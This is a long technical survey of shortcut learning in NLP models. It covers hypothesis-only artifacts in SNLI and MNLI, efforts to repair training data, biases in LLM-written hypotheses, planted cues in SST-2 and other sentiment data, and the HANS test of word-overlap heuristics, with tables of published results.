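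A model that answered from the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old label and get almost everything wrong. The full RoBERTa model got about 73% right on average, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. It did best when a contradiction became an entailment (90%) and worst when a neutral pair became an entailment (42%), though these two figures are approximate because each type of change had only 50 examples. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but the 42% result is an exception. A typical neutral hypothesis adds a detail that the caption doesn't mention, and the model may have kept treating such details as a sign of neutral even after the new premise confirmed them.

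Writing premises by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues automated the idea in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* by swapping in a premise from a random other example. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the right answer is neutral. They counted how often a model changed its answer when it had originally answered entailment or contradiction. Models trained on MNLI changed their answer only 47% to 82% of the time, while models trained on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset with weaker hypothesis cues, did so at least 97% of the time.

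However, strong cues do not always make a model ignore the rest of its input. Classifiers given only part of the input also did very well on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, yet the full models changed their answers in over 97% of cases. A hypothesis-only score is therefore a poor predictor of how a full model will behave.

Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out because of its same-scene assumption. When they checked 50 random SNLI pairings, "neutral" was the correct label for only 70%. One pairing matched a sentence about a man pointing at a chalkboard with one about a person carrying a big bag over rough terrain. If both sentences describe the same person in the same photo, they contradict each other, so a model that answers "contradiction" is right.

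The two kinds of test may give different results because Srikanth and Rudinger's new premises bear directly on the hypothesis, while a random premise is usually unrelated to it. A model might use the premise when it is relevant and otherwise rely on the hypothesis. That would also fit the result of Ignatev and colleagues, but none of these studies compared relevant and irrelevant premises on the same model and examples.

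A low hypothesis-only score does not rule out shortcuts, because some shortcuts depend on both sentences. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, hid the label of each SNLI example in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Each label had three possible combinations, chosen so that neither word revealed the label by itself. A model that saw both sentences could use the code to reach perfect accuracy without doing any inference. Word overlap is a natural example of a cue that takes both sentences to detect.

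Some dataset papers still conclude from low hypothesis-only scores that their dataset requires reasoning over both sentences. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, draws this conclusion from scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. These scores do not rule out cues that depend on both sentences. They are also weaker evidence than they appear to be if the two general-purpose models tested were not first trained on the dataset's hypotheses, because the models then had no chance to learn cues specific to the dataset.

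### Repairing the training data

Gururangan and colleagues advise against the simplest repair, which is to train only on hard examples. They argue that deleting examples can reverse a cue, as with "no", and that models learn real inferences from the easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. They recommend balancing the cues across the labels instead.

Wu and colleagues put this into practice by generating new examples. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to write a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis. To make the labels more reliable, they trained it to give a lower probability to a hypothesis paired with the wrong label. They then used a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI to filter the generated pairs, discarding those whose label it gave a low probability.

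The generator had learned SNLI's cues, and filtering out the pairs that contributed to spurious correlations would have removed about 85% of its output. Wu and colleagues therefore trained it further to avoid such pairs, penalising only the words responsible so that the sentences stayed grammatical. In the final filtering, they worked in batches, recalculating the correlations before each batch and rejecting pairs that strengthened an existing one. The features they checked for correlation with the labels included the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT model, which can pick up cues that nobody has listed. The most thoroughly filtered version had 927,906 pairs, compared with 549,367 usable training pairs in the original SNLI.

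Training on this version made BERT more accurate on SNLI-hard but less accurate on the full test set. If the hard items make up a third of the test set, its accuracy on the easy ones must have fallen from about 95% to 91%. A model that relies less on cues would be expected to do worse on the easy items, since the cues point to the right label there. But errors in the generated labels could also have contributed to the fall. The confidence filter may also have favoured pairs that fit the old cues, because it came from a model trained on the original SNLI.

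Larger models gained less from the repaired data. It raised RoBERTa-large's score on SNLI-hard from 83.6% to 85.1%. With the original data, RoBERTa-large already scored 3.3 points higher than BERT, which was more than BERT gained from the repaired data. The repaired data also did not clearly reduce reliance on word overlap. RoBERTa-base scored 65.3% on HANS after training on SNLI and 66.9% after training on the repaired version, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

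Elazar and colleagues tried an easier fix on MNLI. They added training pairs with random premises, labelled neutral, after which a T5 model changed its answer on 99.7% of their test cases, up from 71.5%. Its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Random pairs share few words, though, so the model could have achieved this by learning that low overlap means neutral. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model relying on overlap can do almost perfectly on their test.

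### Hypotheses written by language models

Many researchers now have language models write data that crowdworkers would once have written. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested whether this avoids the artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B premises from SNLI, along with Bowman and colleagues' instructions, almost unchanged. Each model produced 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 test pairs.

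The artifacts were much stronger in the model-written sets than in the human-written SNLI. BERT classifiers trained on the hypotheses alone scored between 86% and 96% on the model-written sets, compared with 72% on SNLI. A simple classifier limited to ten words exceeded 60% on each model-written set, but on SNLI it did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

The models wrote hypotheses in much the same ways as the crowdworkers but repeated themselves far more. GPT-4 most often contradicted a premise by putting people in a swimming pool. "Swimming" appears 16,281 times in its training hypotheses, 92% of the time in contradictions, so roughly a third of its contradictions use the word. A hypothesis-only BERT model trained on the human-written SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. The models also seem to have copied from the instructions.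 "There", the first word of the example entailment, appears in 16,707 of Mistral's hypotheses, 99% of which are entailments.

Poor labelling does not explain the result. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's. The models also had not simply reproduced SNLI from memory, since their hypotheses shared few words with the human-written ones for the same premises.

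The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. About 2,500 people with different habits wrote SNLI, whereas a single model generated each new dataset. The crowdworkers could also consult a list of frequently asked questions that warned them not to reuse the same sentence, while the models received no such warning and handled each premise separately. Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt, and a different one might have produced more varied hypotheses. They also leave open how much these artifacts would harm a model trained on both sentences.

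More recent work tries to keep the cues out while the hypotheses are being written. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), a study of prompted language models, had two newer models write some hypotheses under instructions to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Such instructions can exclude only cues that are already known. For example, nobody would have known to exclude GPT-4's mentions of swimming pools before Proebsting and Poliak counted them.

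## SST-2 and cues planted by experimenters

SNLI's best-known cues exist because crowdworkers wrote hypotheses to fit a label. In SST-2, film reviewers wrote the sentences for ordinary readers, and crowdworkers only rated them. Many of the words that predict the label express an opinion, so researchers who study shortcuts often plant their own cues.

### How film reviews became SST-2

Socher and colleagues started with 10,662 excerpts from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, half positive and half negative, which Pang and Lee had collected in 2005. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of text, split some excerpts into more than one sentence, which brought the total to 11,855 sentences. It also divided each sentence into nested phrases, from single words up to the whole sentence. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each of the 215,154 different phrases on a slider with 25 positions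 between "very negative" and "very positive". The workers saw the phrases in random order so that the rest of a sentence would not influence how they rated a part of it.

Most workers used only five of the slider's positions, so Socher and colleagues merged the ratings into five classes. Short phrases were mostly neutral, and longer ones tended to express stronger sentiment. For the two-class task they dropped the neutral sentences, about 20% of the total. That left 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

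The version in GLUE has a very different training set. Wang and colleagues write that they use only sentence-level labels, but Hugging Face's online copy, *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2*, has 67,349 training examples, almost ten times the number of training sentences, so most of the examples must be phrases. Some are single words. The first 100 include "heroes" and "generates", both labelled positive, and "disappointments", labelled negative. The development and test sets are the same size as Socher and colleagues' sets of whole sentences.

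Other versions of SST-2 exist, including one on Hugging Face that comes with a warning not to compare its scores with GLUE scores. The GLUE version is slightly unbalanced. According to *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), the larger class makes up 55.8% of the training examples and 50.9% of the development examples. GLUE keeps the test labels hidden, and a score of 93% on the 872 development sentences has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so small differences between models on that set are weak evidence that one is better.

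### Composition, and how far single words go

Negation shows why Socher and colleagues expected that single words would not be enough to judge sentiment. "I liked every single minute of this film" is positive, and "I didn't like a single minute of this film" is negative. Changing one word can also reverse the sentiment without adding "not", as when one of the "most compelling" variations on a theme becomes one of the "least compelling". Negating a negative sentence doesn't necessarily make it positive, since a film that is "not terrible" may not be good.

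Socher et al. (2013) compared their neural network, which builds up the sentiment of a sentence phrase by phrase, with simpler classifiers. One, a bigram Naive Bayes classifier, only adds up evidence from single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

| Test | Bigram Naive Bayes | Phrase-by-phrase network |
|---|---|---|
| All positive and negative test sentences | 83.1% | 85.4% |
| Positive sentences that negation makes negative (21 pairs) | 19.0% | 71.4% |
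| Sentences of the form "X but Y" (131 cases) | 27% | 41% |

The scores for "but" are low partly because a model had to classify both halves correctly as well as the part of the sentence that combines them. The 21 negated pairs are a small sample, but a gap of 52 points is too large to be due to chance. On the full test set, however, the gap is only 2.3 points, and even a classifier that used only single words reached 81.8%. Sentences in which composition reverses the sentiment of the words are evidently too rare to affect the overall score much, just as MNLI contains too few exceptions to the word-matching heuristic.

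### Natural cues in sentiment data

The usual example of a natural cue in sentiment data is a name, such as "Spielberg" in film reviews. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a reviewer who calls Spielberg a great storyteller but didn't like his latest film. The model in the illustration labels the reviewer's sentence positive, but the label changes when "Lee" replaces "Spielberg".

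They also searched for such words automatically in a BERT model trained on SST-2. The search has three steps:

1. List the words that receive the most weight when BERT forms its overall representation of a sentence.
2. Compare the list with one from Yelp reviews and keep the words that matter much more for films. Words like "good" should matter in both.
3. Replace each remaining word with close synonyms and keep it if the model's accuracy changes a lot.

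Crowdworkers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in, and words that did not were counted as shortcuts. Only 32% of the top 50 candidates from SST-2 were confirmed as shortcuts, compared with 100% for a model trained on Amazon reviews of kitchen goods, where the candidates included brand names such as "Pyrex". The confirmed words for SST-2 include "sitcom", "longest" and "recycled", and even these are debatable. For example, "recycled" is part of the criticism in the SST-2 training phrase "already having been recycled more times than i 'd care to count". Wang, Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement can be subjective.

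Hiding the confirmed words during training made little difference. The SST-2 model's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 87.7% on kitchen reviews and fell from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics reviews. The model may never have relied much on these words. But "sitcom" is also unlikely to appear often in reviews of kitchen goods, so this test could hardly have revealed a large effect.

In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) identified shortcuts by a rule instead of human judgement. They count a word as a shortcut if relying on it works on data like the training data but is associated with poor performance on data from another source. In a RoBERTa model for NLI, they found that familiar cues such as "not" and "never" served as signs of contradiction. In a RoBERTa model trained on the sentiment of tweets, almost all the shortcuts contained plain opinion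 words such as "worst" and "Excellent". When this model classified Amazon reviews, it labelled 97.5% of those containing "worst" as negative, treating a relevant word as sufficient evidence. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 25.4 points lower on those reviews than on Amazon reviews overall. Haraguchi and colleagues suggest that many neutral reviews mix praise and complaint and that the model picks up on only one of them.

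Sentiment analysis also has no equivalent of the hypothesis-only classifier, because no part of a film review is supposed to be uninformative by itself. Methods that trace a prediction back to individual words don't reliably show whether a model uses a shortcut either, because they can disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four of these methods to one BERT prediction on an SST-2 sentence that mentions "eastwood". One method ranked the name as the most important word, two ranked it as the least important, and the fourth ranked it in between.

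Longer reviews provide a clearer example of a naturally occurring cue. Bastings and colleagues cite two studies in which BERT models trained on reviews from the film website IMDB largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". But the rating states the reviewer's verdict, so using it is a fault only if the model is meant to understand the rest of the review. Ravuru and Srivastava, whose comparison of training methods is discussed later, found no cue in sentiment data that their models exploited.

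### The planted-cue experiment

Planting a cue removes the doubt about whether it matters to the label. The experiment usually goes as follows:

1. Choose a cue that does not affect the correct label, such as a meaningless marker.
2. Decide how often it goes with each label. Either insert it into existing examples, or select examples in which it already occurs.
3. Fine-tune a model on these data, and fine-tune a second copy of the same model on data without the correlation.
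4. Test both on examples in which the cue is absent, unrelated to the label or attached to the opposite label.
5. Report how far accuracy falls.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a common measure of the cue's strength. It is 0 if the cue and label are unrelated and 1 if the cue perfectly predicts the label.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An experimenter puts one of two markers, A or B, at the start of every sentence in a balanced training set. Positive sentences get A 90% of the time, and negative ones get B 90% of the time. Because the markers and the labels are all equally common, the MCC is simply the difference between the two rates at which A appears:

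P(A | positive) − P(A | negative) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The experimenter then tests the model on 1,000 new sentences, each in three versions. Suppose the marker determines the model's answer on 250 of them, and the model classifies the other 750 by their content and gets 690 right. It then gets 250 + 690 = 940 right with matching markers and 690 with reversed markers.

| Test sentences (invented results) | Model trained with markers | Model trained without markers |
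|---|---|---|
| Every marker matches the label | 94% | 92% |
| No markers | 92% | 92% |
| Every marker is reversed | 69% | 92% |

The 25-point gap between matching and reversed markers equals the share of sentences on which the marker determines the model's answer, provided that the marker never pushes the model toward the label opposite to the one it signals. With reversed markers, the model scores 23 points below the one trained without markers. Papers differ in which gap they report. The middle row shows no loss because this model can still judge a sentence by its content when there is no marker. Removing a cue shows whether the model has also learned the task, while reversing it shows whether the cue can override what the model has learned.

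### Markers in SST-2

Bastings and colleagues planted markers in SST-2, IMDB reviews and a dataset of toxic comments. They wanted to check methods meant to identify the words behind a prediction, so they needed models for which they already knew the important words.

They copied randomly chosen training sentences, inserted new tokens at random positions and labeled each copy according to its tokens. These copies made each training set 20% larger. In the first and simplest version, the token "#0" meant negative and "#1" positive. In the second, these tokens determined the label only if another special token was present. In the third, both tokens appeared, and whichever came first determined the label. For the second and third versions, they also scattered single tokens among the ordinary examples so that one token alone would not reveal the label.

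BERT learned all of these rules. On test sets where every example followed the planted rule, its average accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 50% for a BERT model trained on the original data. On the ordinary SST-2 test, the models trained with markers scored on average 0.6 points below the original model's 93.1%. Someone who saw only the ordinary test score would therefore have had almost no sign that a marker could control the model's answers.

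However, this experiment does not test whether a model learns a shortcut instead of the intended rule when both would work equally well. The label of each added example depended only on the tokens, so in a balanced dataset it contradicted the actual sentiment about half the time. Roughly one training example in twelve thus trained the models to ignore the sentence and rely on the marker, and the rule they learned was correct for their training data.

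### Cues in words, style and topic

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, criticise earlier work for planting cues that were too simple to be realistic. They planted a wider range, using Yelp reviews, online comments labelled with emotions (GoEmotions) and beer reviews rather than SST-2. Their cues fall into three groups:

- **Occurrence:** the word "honestly", any of 15 phrases with a similar meaning, or a sentence that names a country rather than a city.
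- **Style:** formal or casual language, or an imitation of Shakespeare or Hemingway. The language model Llama 2 rewrote the texts.
- **Concept:** in reviews rated for how a beer feels in the mouth, added comments about its aroma or appearance.

Zhou and colleagues added "honestly" to Yelp reviews with a probability that rose by 25 percentage points per star, from 0% for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star reviews. To weaken the cue, they multiplied these probabilities by a number λ between 0 and 1. In the "anti-test" set, they reversed the probabilities.

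For every cue, BERT's accuracy was more than 10 points lower on the anti-test set than on the normal test set. The largest drop, from 91.4% to 20.3%, came from adding "honestly" to GoEmotions comments. The word never appeared in neutral comments in training but appeared in every neutral comment in the anti-test set, so a model that had learned to rule out "neutral" whenever it saw the word would get all of those comments wrong.

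Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned three Llama models, which are much larger than BERT. The table shows how much F1 fell on GoEmotions, averaged over the four emotions, for BERT and two of the Llama models.

| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 22.9 |
| Phrases similar to "honestly" | 33.7 | 8.4 | 19.1 |
| Country or city | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
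| Formal or casual | 49.1 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45.1 | 31.3 | 36.7 |

The Llama models were almost unaffected by the countries and cities but were nearly as vulnerable to style as BERT. The table also counts against part of Zhou and colleagues' criticism. They expected simple, explicit cues to have little effect on large language models, but "honestly" hurt Llama 2 7B's performance far more than the subtler cue, a choice among 15 phrases.

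Larger models did not reliably do better. With formal and casual language on Yelp, Llama 2 13B lost 10.0 points and the 7B model lost 3.0. The 13B model also had the largest drop of any Llama model, 56.2 points with "honestly" on Yelp, but that drop was not statistically significant.

They also tested three methods designed to resist spurious cues, and none worked against every cue. One of them, A2R, first selects the sentences that seem to justify the label. On Yelp it lost only 0.4 points to the country and city cue, compared with 33.4 for BERT, probably because the cue came in a separate sentence that A2R could discard. A2R could not discard a writing style this way, and it lost 36.2 points to the imitations of authors, slightly more than BERT.

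### Training a model to explain its answers

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, used planted cues to test a remedy for shortcut learning. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 either to give only a label or to write a short explanation before the label. One of their four datasets was e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human-written explanations, which they reduced to two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

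They left the texts unchanged and selected 500 training examples with one label and a certain property, and 500 with the other label and without the property, so the MCC between property and label was 1. The properties were length above the median, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two clusters that a program had formed by grouping similar texts. The test examples came from the original data, where the properties were not tied to the label in this way.

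On e-SNLI, the planted cues lowered the label-only model's accuracy by 20.3 points on average, from 91.6% to 71.4%. The model that wrote explanations lost 4.9 points, from 89.2% to 84.4%. Writing explanations also reduced the correlation between the planted property and the model's answers from 0.49 to 0.18. Two of the paper's tables give different accuracies for the label-only model with the present-tense cue (76.0% and 85.8%), so that model's average loss may be closer to 18 points. The benefit was smaller on the other datasets. Explanations reduced the average loss from 15.1 to 6.0 points in fact checking, from 11.2 to 4.7 in detecting offensive posts, and from 5.1 to 3.9 in choosing the more plausible of two sentences.

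It is less clear why the explanations helped. Ludan and colleagues expected them to direct the model towards features people consider relevant. But about a quarter of the benefit remained when they swapped explanations between training examples with the same label, so that the text no longer fitted the example. They suggest that having to write any text may reduce the model's reliance on the cue. Explanations generated by GPT-3 worked almost as well as human ones, with a gain of 10.1 points on e-SNLI compared with 13.1.

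When there was no cue, the method lowered the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model by about 1.8 points across the four datasets and that of the smallest by 13.2. The strength of the cue was varied in only one case, the text clusters on e-SNLI, and there explanations improved accuracy only when the correlation was above about 0.8.

### Are planted cues too artificial?

Few natural cues are that strong. For example, "sleeping" occurs in only 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, so even if it never appeared with another label, its MCC with contradiction would be about 0.15. SNLI has many weak cues like this, whereas a typical planted-cue experiment uses a single strong one. Ludan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work and suggest studying several weak cues at once. A remedy that works against one perfect cue may not help a model trained on ordinary data.

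The main argument for planted cues is that nobody knows how strongly a natural cue influences a model, and researchers don't always agree that it is spurious. With a planted cue, the experimenter knows how closely it follows the label and that it should not affect the answer, and can train an otherwise similar model without it. Experimenters can also vary the cue's strength to see how the damage grows. Zhou and colleagues found that the gap between the normal and reversed tests usually shrank as they lowered λ. Selecting examples, as Ludan and colleagues did, makes the cue more natural, since plural nouns and long sentences occur in ordinary text, but the correlation is still artificial.

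Planted cues can also show which methods work for finding natural ones. Bastings and colleagues found that, for the BERT models trained on SST-2 with a single marker, a simple method that measures how sensitive the output is to each word ranked the marker first 99% of the time. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, did so between 29% and 81% of the time, depending on its settings. When Haraguchi and colleagues looked for natural shortcuts, they used integrated gradients to decide which words to hide first, so their search may have missed some.

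## HANS and the three heuristics it is built to defeat

McCoy and colleagues built HANS from sentence pairs in which every hypothesis contains only words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. With HANS, researchers change only the test, whereas in the planted-cue experiments on SST-2 they change the training data.

### The three heuristics

Each heuristic is a rule for answering "entailment" without working out what the sentences mean.

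| Heuristic | Assumption | A pair where it succeeds | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The judges heard the actors resigned" → "The judges heard the actors" |
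| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" → "The judges shouted" | "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" → "The artist slept" |

A constituent is a group of words that forms a grammatical unit, such as a clause. In "The judges heard the actors resigned", "the actors resigned" is a constituent, but "The judges heard the actors" is not, because it includes only part of that clause.

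The heuristics are nested. Every constituent is an unbroken run of words, and every such run uses only words from the premise. If C(p), S(p) and L(p) are the sets of hypotheses that the constituent, subsequence and lexical overlap heuristics accept for a premise p, then

C(p) ⊆ S(p) ⊆ L(p).

For example, under all three heuristics, "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" entails "The judges shouted". It also entails "The lawyer knew" under the subsequence and lexical overlap heuristics, and "The judges knew the lawyer" under only the lexical overlap heuristic. A model that has learned only the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore fail on the non-entailed pairs for all three heuristics.

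### Why models might learn them

McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn the heuristics because these usually give the right label on MNLI. Their counts for lexical overlap were given earlier, and the table adds their counts for the other two heuristics.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
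| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Because the heuristics are nested, the counts in each row include those in the rows below.

Even the 261 contradicting pairs may not teach a model much about grammar. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever the premise has an extra negation. That leaves 128 exceptions in the whole training set, some of which do depend on word order. For example, "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

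An earlier pilot study suggests that models do learn the negation shortcut. In *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, McCoy and Linzen (2018) tested five recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, on 88 pairs such as "The Knights believed the story was awful" and "The Knights believed the story". The correct answer was always non-entailment, and the networks' accuracy ranged from 3% to 24%. Most of their correct answers were on pairs with a negation in the premise only, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance" and "They heard the tapes". When McCoy and Linzen removed the negation words, which do not affect the correct label in these pairs, accuracy fell to 0–3%.

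Counterexamples are probably rare because of how crowdworkers write hypotheses. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that workers reused the premise's words to save effort when they needed an entailed hypothesis. A worker who needs a false hypothesis has little reason to reuse those words in a misleading way. Given "The book on the table is blue", few people would write "The table is blue". McCoy and colleagues therefore expect the same imbalance in any NLI dataset that crowdworkers write this way, although they counted examples only in MNLI.

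"Right for the Wrong Reasons", the paper that introduced HANS, also suggests that a model's design affects which heuristics it is likely to learn. A model that ignores word order can easily learn the lexical overlap heuristic, one that reads words in sequence might favour the subsequence heuristic, and one that receives a sentence's grammatical structure might favour the constituent heuristic.

### How the test pairs are made

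HANS has ten templates for each heuristic, five for pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer and five for pairs where it gives the wrong one. A template is a sentence pattern with slots for nouns, verbs and other words. For example, one subsequence template has the premise "The N<sub>1</sub> P the N<sub>2</sub> V" and the hypothesis "The N<sub>2</sub> V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. Filling the slots gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Some templates have several versions, such as one that attaches the extra phrase to the object instead of the subject.

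McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, giving 15,000 entailed and 15,000 non-entailed pairs. Although the three heuristics are nested, they kept the groups of pairs separate. In the lexical overlap pairs, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of words from the premise, and in the subsequence pairs, it is never a constituent of the premise.

Several controls rule out other explanations for a model's answers:

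- **Plausibility.** A model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, mostly people doing things that any of them might do to another. A lawyer can visit a doctor as easily as a doctor can visit a lawyer.
- **Familiar verbs.** To see that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", a model has to know that a whole clause can follow "believed". McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each of the relevant constructions.
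- **Labels.** Models trained on MNLI choose among three labels, but HANS has only two. McCoy and colleagues took each model's highest-scoring label and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment.

HANS merges the neutral and contradiction labels because some pairs could fit either one. For example, if the premise is that the judge helped the actor, the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, since the actor may also have helped the judge. But a reader might take the premise to imply that the help went only one way, which would make the hypothesis a contradiction.

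Adding the neutral and contradiction scores, instead of taking the top label and then merging, made little difference, because the models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability. The two methods would disagree if, for example, a model gave entailment a probability of 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%. The top label would be entailment, but the other two would add up to 60%. Training the models with only two labels from the start also gave similar results. Trained this way, BERT got 4% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, 2% of the subsequence pairs and 20% of the constituent pairs.

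### The 2019 results

McCoy and colleagues used MNLI to train four models that represent sentences in different ways. DAM, the Decomposable Attention Model, matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis and has no information about their order. ESIM is a recurrent network. SPINN receives a parse, an analysis of the sentence's grammatical structure, as part of its input and follows it to combine words into phrases. The fourth model, BERT, was the only one with large-scale pretraining.

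The table gives accuracy in per cent. The three figures in each HANS column are for the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent pairs, in that order.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72 | 99, 100, 97 | 1, 2, 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98, 100, 99 | 1, 2, 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96, 96, 93 | 2, 6, 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95, 99, 98 | 16, 4, 16 |

The models answered "entailment" almost every time, and nine of the twelve scores on non-entailed pairs are below 10%.

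DAM does not receive word order, so "The lawyer visited the doctors" and "The doctors visited the lawyer" are the same input to it. It has to give a swapped sentence the same label as an identical copy of the premise, which made its errors on these pairs almost unavoidable. ESIM receives word order but did no better. SPINN rejected more of the non-entailed constituent pairs than DAM and ESIM did, but it also rejected more of the entailed ones, so it seems to have been slightly less inclined to accept constituents in general.

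BERT's averages conceal large differences between constructions. The next table lists all 15 non-entailed cases with BERT's accuracy on each.

| Heuristic | Example of a non-entailed pair | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% |
| | "The senators were helped by the managers" → "The senators helped the managers" | 0% |
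| | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" → "The banker called the tourists" | 18% |
| | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" → "The doctors saw the manager" | 25% |
| | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" → "The presidents saw the tourists" | 39% |
| Subsequence | "The senators paid in the office danced" → "The senators paid in the office" | 0% |
| | "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" → "The senator saw the actor" | 1% |
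| | "The managers heard the secretary resigned" → "The managers heard the secretary" | 2% |
| | "The managers near the scientist shouted" → "The scientist shouted" | 6% |
| | "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" → "The actors presented the doctors" | 10% |
| Constituent | "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" → "The doctors resigned" | 0% |
| | "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" → "The athletes saw the author" | 1% |
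| | "Probably the artists saw the authors" → "The artists saw the authors" | 8% |
| | "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" → "The lawyer saw the banker" | 22% |
| | "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" → "The senators ran" | 49% |

Some of these sentences are hard for people too. "The senators paid in the office danced" makes sense only if someone else paid the senators. But BERT failed on every pair that swapped the subject and object, which is about the simplest change of meaning that English word order allows.

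BERT correctly rejected 39% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs with conjunctions (sentences with "and"), but it also wrongly rejected 23% of the entailed ones, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" and "The secretaries saw the actors". It was only 16 percentage points more likely to reject a conjunction pair when rejecting it was correct.

BERT's 49% accuracy on clauses that begin with words like "if" and "unless" is better evidence of understanding. BERT accepted nearly all the matching entailed pairs, in which the clause begins with a word like "because", so it must have been using the difference between these words about half the time. However, it did not apply the difference to the main clause. Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it often rejected the conclusion that the doctor resigned, but it always accepted the conclusion that the lawyer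 danced.

BERT did worse on subsequences than on constituents, even though every constituent is also a subsequence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence constructions may be harder, or that BERT may have learned a general rule with exceptions for certain constituents. Another possibility is that BERT did worst on subsequences because its training data, MNLI, contained the fewest counterexamples of that kind. Subtracting each row of the MNLI counts from the one above leaves 189 counterexamples that contradict only the lexical overlap heuristic and 14 that contradict the subsequence heuristic without involving a constituent, compared with 58 for constituents. The shortage of counterexamples can't be the whole explanation, because SPINN learned from the same data and did worst on lexical overlap.

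### The same pattern in ordinary sentences

HANS sentences are artificial, but models make similar errors on sentences written by people. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on all of SNLI. It grouped the pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. The table shows BERT's accuracy for four of the seven groups.

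| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% or more, but not all | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Under 20%, but not zero | 55.5% | 96.7% |

When the premise and hypothesis had complete word overlap, BERT did about as badly on the non-entailed pairs as McCoy and colleagues' BERT did on HANS. RoBERTa got only 17.6% of these pairs right. In one of them, the premise is "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and the hypothesis has the young man giving the hug.

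A single new word in the hypothesis can break the pattern. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose to 83.0% when at least 80% of the hypothesis's words, but not all of them, appeared in the premise. The new word often reveals the answer. For instance, if the premise mentions two men in wheelchairs and the hypothesis two women, a model can detect the mismatch by comparing "men" with "women", without using the grammar. The shortcut that HANS detects is therefore narrower than a general preference for similar sentences, because it applies when every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

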